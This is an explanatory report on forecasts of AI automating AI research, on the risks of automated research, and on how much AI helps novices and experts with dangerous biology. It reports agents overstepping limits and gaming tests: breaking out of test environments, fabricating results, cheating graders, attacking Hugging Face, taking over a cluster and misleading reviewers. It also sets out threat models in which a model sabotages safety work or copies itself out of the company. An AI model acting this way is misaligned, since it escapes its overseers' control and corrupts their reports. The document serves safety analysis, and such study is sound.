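| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 | METR's estimates are about right and nobody deliberately slows down much |

The November forecast combines several methods. Extending the recent rise in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027, even if automation brings no further acceleration. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads gives late 2027. Extending the productivity figures that staff report gives mid-2028. None of these methods requires *r* to be above 1, because they only estimate when AI will be good enough to replace the researchers. The feedback loop determines what happens to the pace of research after that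 point.

Lifland and colleagues also ran their full model, which includes the loop, and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The median date was February 2027. This is the least convincing of their results. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large, so the model had just failed a test, and the remaining futures were ones that had very low probability in the model. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. The group said it had published quickly and might have made errors, and it reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong.

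Much of the change also comes from a single assessment of one company, and METR's estimate of AI's share in the acceleration was partly a guess. Older forecasts were far more cautious. In an August 2025 survey by METR, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute, which combines computing power and software efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. Both groups answered before most of the evidence from 2026 was available, so their forecasts are more useful for judging how surprising that year was than for predicting what comes next.

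In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%. He thinks the forecasts moved in the right direction, many of them months later than they should have, but he worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than just a possibility. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028.

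## Why automated AI research is seen as dangerous

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the non-profit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that letting AI take over AI research is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter that also called it a serious risk but did not explain in detail why.

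IFP, an American think tank, examined the letter's claims in a 2026 report. It found good evidence that companies are getting closer to automating their research. The arguments that this would be dangerous are more qualitative, and IFP could neither confirm nor rule them out. Automation could make dangers arrive sooner, or it could worsen them or create new ones by reducing human oversight.

### Less time to test and prepare

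If AI progress doubled in speed, a company's three-month safety review of a new model would see as much progress as six months did before. By the end of the review, the model would be further behind the company's best work than it would have been at the old pace.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) write in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. The table shows how much progress, measured at the old pace, would happen in that time. METR found that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as the old pace, and OpenAI's Critical level requires five times the 2024 pace.

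| Pace of AI progress | Progress during a three-month review | Progress during two years of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 3 months | 2 years |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 4 years |
| Five times as fast | 15 months | 10 years |

Clymer and colleagues use the term "adaptation lag" for the problem that developers may not manage to build and test protections for one model before the next one needs different protections. Governments can prepare only after they learn of a dangerous ability and before reckless or malicious people get hold of it. IFP worries most about fields where attackers can use a new ability before anyone can develop and deploy a defence. In its most extreme scenario, jumps as large as the one Claude Mythos made in hacking would come every week or even every day.

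That scenario needs a very strong feedback loop, and nobody knows whether the loop is that strong. IFP points out that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, and that full automation might only keep progress going at its current rate. METR's November assessment weakens the first point for Anthropic, because it included models the public had not seen. METR also saw no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times during the assessment, and The Indian Express quotes METR as saying it is "not confident" in the result.

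Companies could also speed up their safety reviews. If AI research moved twice as fast but AI tools cut the three-month review to six weeks, the field would advance no further during a review than it did before. This could work well for automated tests, but it would help much less with laws that have to pass through a legislature or problems that appear only after people have used a model for months.

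### Losing track of how models are built

At a company where AI agents write the training code, produce the training data and grade the results, people could approve every step without really understanding it. Clymer and colleagues describe several ways a misaligned model could exploit this. It could slip dangerous goals into its successor's training data, falsify a safety experiment, or add bugs that delay one. If the company used it to judge other models, it could fail to report their bad behaviour. It could also use chips meant for experiments for its own research.

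All of this assumes that a model has an unwanted goal that persists across many tasks and can hide what it is doing from people and monitoring software. To shape its successors deliberately, it would also have to be able to give another model a particular goal, which human researchers still can't do reliably.

It is easier to imagine the problem arising without a plan. A model that has learned to cheat on programming tests might write training exercises that reward cheating, and if nobody noticed the mistake, the next model would learn to cheat too.

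AI agents already do things their users don't want. In May 2026, METR published a report on agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents broke out of test environments, made up results or tried to cover their tracks. The incidents show that the problem exists at several companies, but we can't tell how common it is without knowing how many tasks the agents did.

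### The Hugging Face incident

A far more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was running agents on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found an unapproved message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that, according to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, about 700 of them eventually took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

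Some of the tests were impossible to solve. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the agents found ways to cheat and tried to get an automated grader to accept the results. They attacked Hugging Face to learn how to exploit the testing system. IFP adds that they took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters.

Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. They seem to have been trying to succeed at the tests by means OpenAI would never have allowed. This is good evidence that agents inside a laboratory can go far beyond their instructions, but it isn't evidence of a plan to take over the laboratory or influence future models.

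Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is an impression, and the halfway point is hard to define. But the incident undermines the hope that agents given separate tasks would keep to them. In records quoted by Mother Jones, one agent first tried to delay, then apparently agreed to help the group by running an experiment that would make it fail its own test.

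The investigation also showed how difficult it can be to find out what AI systems have done. METR's team of three relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, because they didn't have time to go through the records by hand. They didn't notice any lies from the model, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the investigation, had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he thinks that he probably will with future models.

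Anthropic had similar incidents on a smaller scale. In three cases, Claude models got into real computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. In a fourth, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet, which AISI had deliberately let it access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

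Better security would probably have prevented some of these incidents, and the Claude models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. But an agent is much harder to isolate during research than during a test, because research requires access to the company's code, data and chips.

### Models that only the company has seen

Governments and the public mostly learn what a model can do just before its release or afterward, by which time the company may have used it for months. The clearest example is the three recent models that METR studied at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic built them over about six months, and they caused the acceleration and productivity gains that METR described. One finished training in July and was still unreleased in early November. At double the old pace, that delay of at least three months allows for as much progress as at least six months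 did before.

Anyone who judges AI progress from public models will therefore be out of date, and will fall further behind as progress speeds up. Companies also run their models with far more computing power than ordinary users can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that they use roughly 10,000 times as much.

A model can also do harm before its release. Thieves can steal it, or it can break into other companies' systems, as happened in July. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the British and American government institutes tested models only before release and had no way to track models that companies used internally. METR has since examined internal models at several companies, but only because the companies agreed. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement in ETV Bharat that it is difficult for outsiders to get a strong sense of the pace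 because most research happens inside frontier companies.

Unreleased models are not new, however. METR's assessment also covered one that Anthropic built in 2022. A delay before release may mean that a company is testing a model properly, and Anthropic gave defenders time to repair software by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Releasing dangerous models sooner would close the gap between internal and public models, but it would make the public less safe. The stronger complaint is that governments and independent testers often can't examine unreleased models either, although companies could give them access without a public release.

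### A lead that rivals cannot close

If automated research makes one company much faster than its competitors, a small lead could become a very large one. Suppose two companies are six months apart, and the leader starts improving its models five times as fast while its rival continues at the old pace. A year later, the leader has made five years of progress and the rival has made one, so the gap has grown from six months to four and a half years. If both had sped up equally, the gap would still be six months of progress.

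IFP argues that such a company could gain great economic power, or a decisive advantage in areas such as hacking and persuasion. It calls this risk speculative but points out that companies have often used imbalances of power in ways that caused widespread harm. A state with the most capable AI could gain similar advantages over other states. IFP nevertheless recommends that the United States extend its lead in AI to gain more time and leverage to manage the risks. That makes sense if one trusts the American government with the lead, but other governments could reasonably see that lead as dangerous.

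The argument assumes that rivals can't copy whatever makes the leader fast, but there is little evidence yet that they can't. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Claude Mythos in AISI's hacking tests. Anthropic also withheld details from METR's public report, partly because they could help other developers go faster.

Clymer and colleagues warn that thieves who stole an AI system capable of research could use it to build better ones without talented researchers of their own. A model might also copy itself out of the company and keep improving elsewhere, becoming extremely dangerous only months or years later. But they accept that wider access to AI could strengthen defences and spread power more evenly. Strong security makes theft less likely but helps one company keep its lead, so no single policy removes both the danger of theft and the danger of concentrated power.

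### Automating safety research too

The most hopeful reply to these arguments is that AI can also speed up alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents this as a way for safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. IFP cites an earlier Anthropic project in which AI models and two human researchers each had five to seven days to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97% improvement and the human researchers 23%.

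In a larger test in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten common problems to fix in small, openly available models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). These included deception, seeking power, giving in to jailbreaks and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.

For each problem, four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their results and tried again. They were not allowed to train the model to imitate a stronger one, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the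 model's general abilities.

A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. If a model gave honest answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score to uneven results. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would score 40%, and a method that made no progress on one of them would score zero.

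Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, so someone still has to choose a varied set of tests.

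Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours each. The researchers covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers.

The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues say. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The comparison shows that AI can try many more ideas than people can, but it is weak evidence about whose ideas are better. However, giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, which is some evidence that they didn't need help choosing a direction.

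In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the same ten problems in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet 5's solution used only about 2,400 training examples. If this approach keeps working, each generation of AI could help align a stronger one. The test covered only the ten chosen problems, so it doesn't show that the two versions were almost equally safe overall.

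Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden method. None of the methods the researchers reported as their best came from cheating. However, the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say that a model that pursued high scores more strongly could behave worse.

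### Where automated safety research could fall short

The experiment worked because computers could quickly measure whether a method had succeeded. But nobody has a benchmark for a kind of misbehaviour that has never been seen. Other problems may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than general ability, for which feedback is easier to get. In that case, automation would speed up both kinds of research and still leave safety further behind.

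*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, 2026) argues that automated safety research could mislead a company even if the agents were not trying to sabotage the work. Much alignment research has no clear test of success, and people often misjudge it in predictable ways. If agents learn to produce work that reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that reviewers tend to miss. The agents may also share training and make the same mistakes, so agreement between a hundred of them could be much weaker evidence than agreement between a hundred people. A company might then release a dangerous model because it had a convincing but mistaken report that the model was safe.

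This objection is strong against letting agents make the final decision about whether a model is safe, but much weaker against using them for narrow tasks with good tests, such as those Chen and colleagues chose. Even for those tasks, people would have to check that success on the tests carried over to work outside them.

### Help for defenders and time to react

Faster AI progress could also make people safer by giving defenders better tools, as Project Glasswing did. But its partners had a head start only because Anthropic chose to give them one, and they still had to fix each flaw they found and get the fixes to users. If AI speeds up finding flaws but not fixing them, attackers may gain more than defenders. Clymer and colleagues say they are uncertain which side would benefit more across catastrophic risks.

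The pace may also rise gradually enough for people to react. Clymer and colleagues think growing automation is unlikely to surprise developers, because they can track how much code their agents write, how long a task the agents can complete and how useful staff find them. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself. Human researchers can therefore still notice problems and stop.

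A gradual change gives governments time to respond only if they can see it happening, and people outside the companies have less warning than those inside. METR dated the start of the acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025, but it published its independent estimate more than a year later, in November 2026.

OpenAI partly accepts this concern. It says that self-improving AI could help with alignment, but that this does not necessarily mean OpenAI should pursue rapid self-improvement. According to ABC News, OpenAI thinks the decision must depend on whether people can keep control and on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks".

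### Four minimum safeguards

In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and help. They did not say what would count as meaningful approval, and a person could approve a change without understanding it. Clymer and colleagues tried to make the idea more practical after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. Their paper has contributors from Western organisations and Chinese ones, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab.

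They recommend that a company have two safeguards in place by the time AI agents do most of its internal research and engineering. First, staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models and why it believes they are safe. Staff should not rely on AI to assess the evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. Second, the company should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for example by starting a training run without permission. Both safeguards should work even if the agents try to get around them.

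Clymer and colleagues say a company has reached this point when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. Anthropic may already have been close in October 2026. METR's central figures imply that AI made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast, so losing AI would slow progress by roughly 40%. Losing half the staff would slow it by 50% if progress is proportional to staff, but by less if researchers often duplicate each other's work. The pace of progress is only a rough substitute for productivity, but Anthropic could easily ask its managers which loss would be worse.

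The other two safeguards should be ready before AI can rapidly improve itself, or other AI systems, to a catastrophic level. Companies should quickly tell their governments about any potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. They should also protect their most important software against theft by well-funded attackers, their own employees and the AI systems themselves.

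Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophic level of capability as the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. AI would have to reach that level quickly, for example within a year, with no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give. It would also have to use less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, a generous limit for what Clymer and colleagues call "little compute". They accept that AI may never meet these conditions if software improvements alone can't produce such rapid gains.

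The four safeguards are recommendations, and the two thresholds do not bind any company. Protection against the best-funded attackers would probably be the hardest safeguard to achieve, because it goes far beyond what leading companies did in 2025 and would take years. A company that started when the paper appeared and needed just over two years would finish in 2027, when some forecasters now expect AI to be able to replace the best human researchers.

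## How much AI helps people do dangerous biology

Nobody can study dangerous biology as directly as METR could measure the pace of AI research at Anthropic, using the company's own records. Making the components of a weapon to see whether AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A Microsoft team designed 76,000 DNA sequences on a computer to test the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. It never made any of them to see whether they worked, because of a warning that doing so might look like weapons development.

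Researchers therefore have to use substitutes. They give AI models written exams and compare people who do computer tasks with and without AI. In one large trial, novices tried to produce a harmless virus in a real laboratory. AI looks very helpful in the exams and much less helpful in the laboratory.

### Written exams

The best-known exam is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions are about finding out why an experiment failed, a skill that people mostly learn from experience. Three dozen leading experts each took part of the test and averaged 22%. By the spring of 2026, the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own, about as well as teams of the best human virologists.

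The scoring makes the experts look worse than they are. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and a correct answer has to pick out every true one. Someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time will get about 22% of six-statement questions right, while someone who judges each correctly 91% of the time will get about 57%. The models are still ahead, but the gap in knowledge may be much smaller than the gap in scores.

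The experts could look things up but could not use AI or ask colleagues. They also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while a scientist with a failed experiment might think about it for days.

Models have done well in other areas of biology too. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review by a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, reports that in a data analysis test, Claude Mythos Preview solved 30% of the problems that a panel of experts could not.

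SecureBio also publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on several tests into one score, much as Epoch AI's index does for general ability. The tests range from troubleshooting laboratory work to writing code that runs laboratory machines. SecureBio finds that scores have clearly risen across model generations, though some newer models score below older ones in the same family.

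Those newer models score lower because their developers have trained them to refuse risky questions or added filters that block the answers, and the index counts refusals against them. Suppose an older model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Its successor refuses 30 and gets 49 of the other 70 right. The successor scores one point lower, even though 70% of its answers were right. We can't use the 70% instead, because the questions it refused may have been harder.

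The index therefore combines a model's capabilities with its tendency to refuse. It is a reasonable measure of the danger from an ordinary user who accepts a refusal, but it understates the danger from someone who has a jailbreak or a stolen copy of the model.

Even a perfect measure of a model's knowledge would not show how much a novice could do with the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, who ran the laboratory trial, point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) that experts write the exam questions and use technical language. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention, what to ask next or whether the model's answer makes sense.

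### Novices working on a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could get useful answers from the models. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and gave them problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Some participants had only the internet, while others could also question several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

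With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times as high, after adjusting for differences between people and tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success, not the success rates. Starting from 5% accuracy, an odds ratio of 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with AI, compared with 22% for experts. On a similar test about human pathogens, AI raised novices' score from 10% to 41%, compared with 31% for experts. Experts still outscored novices with AI on a molecular biology test, 33% to 25%.

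These comparisons set novices with AI against experts without it, so they don't show that AI has made expertise worthless. An expert with the same models might do better than either group. The experts may also have had less time per question than the novices.

The models alone often outscored the novices using them. In molecular biology, the models scored 49%, almost double the score of novices with AI. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some were apparently rejecting good advice. Deferring to a model could be risky in a laboratory, where one confident mistake by the model can ruin weeks of work.

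AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues had given participants the most important scientific paper in advance, and they think this removed much of AI's advantage. If so, part of what AI gave novices on other tasks was a quick way to find the right source. The result is weak evidence, because they accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help.

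The study's sample is also small for such a large claim. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, did the written tests. The other 47 could program, and most did one coding task each. The participants knew whether they had AI, which could have affected how hard they tried.

About 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards, a poor result for the safeguards of mid-2025. Developers have strengthened them since, so the figure is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

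### Experts with AI

Developers run trials with trained biologists and publish the results when they release a model. The gains measured in these trials have grown. In a trial OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on tasks related to biological threats, some with GPT-4 and some without. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

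Anthropic found a much larger effect for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Its trials included 33 doctoral-level biologists. Those with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. According to Hindustan Times, the models helped experts work much faster and write better plans for complex virology experiments, but every plan still contained errors that would have made it fail.

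The scores could rise this much without producing a single plan that would work if one mistake is enough to ruin a plan. For a plan with ten critical steps, the table shows the chance that the whole plan is correct, assuming errors in different steps are independent.

| Chance that each step is correct | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Improving each step from 70% to 90% would greatly raise the plan's score, but the plan would still usually fail. A further improvement to 99% would raise the score by less but make success likely. Real experimenters can also notice a failure and try again, so a plan with errors can still be useful to a skilled team. For both reasons, the finding that all the plans contained critical errors is less reassuring than it sounds.

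Anthropic's evaluators also found that when an expert proposed something unworkable, the models often elaborated on it enthusiastically. One evaluator wrote that Mythos had suggested steps "which would actually guarantee failure". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied the people behind Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. Her argument is strong for novices working alone but much weaker for a team that includes people who can check the advice.

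That may be why Anthropic worries more about well-funded groups. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons. The two statements are compatible because CB-2 requires a model to substitute for a rare specialist.

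In all of these trials, evaluators judged written work, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The developers also chose the tasks and published the results themselves, though Anthropic's statement about well-resourced actors does not flatter its product.

### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience tried to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI, so any large difference between the groups should be due to AI.

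People could join the trial only if they had done no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory work. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Of the 153 participants, 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, with all AI tools blocked.

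Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks, three of which formed the core of the process. Staff gave them safety training and told them what result to aim for, but not how to achieve it. Participants had to pick the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as many times as they liked.

Hong and colleagues' main question, which they registered in advance, was whether AI would help more people complete all three core tasks. The judges didn't know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and advised on its design. This could be a conflict of interest, but the blind judging and advance registration left little room for a funder to influence the result.

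Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the researchers when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Almost everyone had expected AI to help much more, and the tasks were far harder than expected for both groups. Such trials are rare because of the work involved. METR (2026) reports that this one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test.

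### What nine completions can show

Only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks, too few to settle whether AI helped. If two more people with AI had finished, the completion rates would have been 7.8% with AI and 6.6% without it, which would have suggested that AI helped slightly.

People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish as people without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would be without AI.

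Hong and colleagues also calculated how likely their trial was to detect a real benefit, given how few people succeeded without AI. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The trial is therefore decent evidence against the enormous benefits one might expect from the exam scores, but it could easily have missed a doubling of the odds.

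Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives about an 86% probability that AI helps at all.

Hong and colleagues' estimate for completing all three core tasks is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each task would give almost 3, more than twice that estimate. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it could still be closer to the truth because it uses far more of the data.

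Other measures also suggest a small benefit. On the easiest core task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People with AI also started more tasks and got further before they failed. Some of them might have finished if they had been given more than eight weeks.

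Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says these results give "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems right for the models and people studied.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, join the tasks into a single project or hide what they were doing, and the virus was harmless. In other ways it was harder, because participants could work only during the sessions and couldn't ask another person for help, whereas a determined group could take a year and recruit a biology student.

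Participants may also have used the models badly. All of them had four hours of training in using AI, and those in the AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day, yet 40% of that group never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used the models more did no better on the easiest task, so more use alone would probably not have changed much. Both groups said YouTube helped them more than any other resource, perhaps because watching somebody do a task is a better way to learn it than reading instructions.

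An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with staff who had never done laboratory work, had a similar outcome. According to NTI, more people completed the laboratory tasks with AI than without it, but the study was too small to show that AI was the reason.

### Bad advice and unskilled hands

Many people took the trial as proof that the need for hands-on skill protects us. Biologists often call this skill tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to write down. If lacking it were the only obstacle, better chatbots wouldn't help much, because text couldn't teach it.

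A later study of the same trial weakens this interpretation. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND, an American think tank, examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, November 2026). They concentrated on one core task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the hands-on work. Models should be good at this kind of choice because it requires no physical skill.

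In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for the task and 12 eventually succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. So fewer than 44 people had a good plan but failed to carry it out in the lab.

By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 people were using the wrong materials, and another four had the right materials but the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, so the success rate for the hands-on work may have been as high as 41% rather than the 21% the original count implied.

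If all 60 people had started with a correct plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether the others would have failed even with a correct plan. Of the 29 people who had one, 17 failed, so hands-on skill still mattered a great deal.

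Rodriguez and colleagues blame much of the problem on the models, which often gave wrong advice. Joe Torres, who led the original trial, had likewise told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". However, the new counts cover only the people with AI. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested the right materials at similar rates, so the models didn't improve people's choices compared with the internet, but they may not have made them worse either.

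SecureBio's *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, goes further and argues that people lump together skills that differ enormously in difficulty. A novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. Jia and colleagues think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. They point out that American universities award more than 130,000 degrees in biology and biomedicine a year, and that thousands of school and university students enter an annual competition to engineer living things.

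The trial partly supports them. More than half of the people without AI completed the easiest core task within eight weeks without being taught, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. But fewer than one in fifteen completed all three. The students in Jia and colleagues' examples also mostly have teachers, working equipment and no need for secrecy. Basic skills are probably a weaker barrier than many people assume, but the whole project may still be hard.

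Machines could also do some of the hands-on laboratory work. NTI describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory owned by Ginkgo Bioworks. Such laboratories can automate particular procedures, but they can't yet switch flexibly between all the tasks a human researcher does. The companies that own them can also check what customers are doing.

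### Waiting for a trial with newer models

The participants used models from the summer of 2025, which were more than a year old by late 2026. The newest of these arrived only in the last weeks of the trial. In the six months Active Site took to publish its results, developers released four frontier models that were more capable in biology.

Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026, but no results from it, or from any other randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models, appear to have come out by early December. The best evidence on novices is therefore about outdated models, and this could continue if each trial takes longer than the gap between model generations.

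Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants in 2025. The new models also cope much better with badly written questions, which novices often write. Torres had a similar impression of the models released soon after his trial.

This is a good reason to expect a larger benefit in the next trial, but it doesn't measure that benefit. Better advice would help the people who failed because of a bad plan. It might do little for the 17 who failed despite a good plan, unless the models have also got better at explaining physical work or recognising mistakes in photographs.

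Forecasters expect the risk of disaster to rise less than proportionally with the benefit AI gives novices. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to about double if a future trial found a fivefold benefit.

Another trial of novices would also leave out the people who may gain most from AI. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Hindustan Times that people with advanced degrees in biology might be more likely to benefit. There seems to be no published randomised trial comparing experts with and without AI in a laboratory. Torres says researchers also lack good data on people who know little biology but are very good at using AI. A trial that included both groups would be more informative than a larger trial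 with the same kind of undergraduates.

### Biological design tools

Besides chatbots, biological design tools could also help people do dangerous biology. These are models trained on biological sequences or structures that propose new proteins or genomes. A chatbot can explain known biology to someone without the training, while a design tool could produce something no expert has made before. Most of these tools exist to help scientists develop medicines and vaccines.

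In the most striking result so far, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and can't infect people. *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (Igiogbe, 2026) reports that one of the models, Evo 2, was trained on roughly 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. The researchers trained the models further on one small, well-studied virus and thousands of its relatives, then used them to generate new genomes of the same kind.

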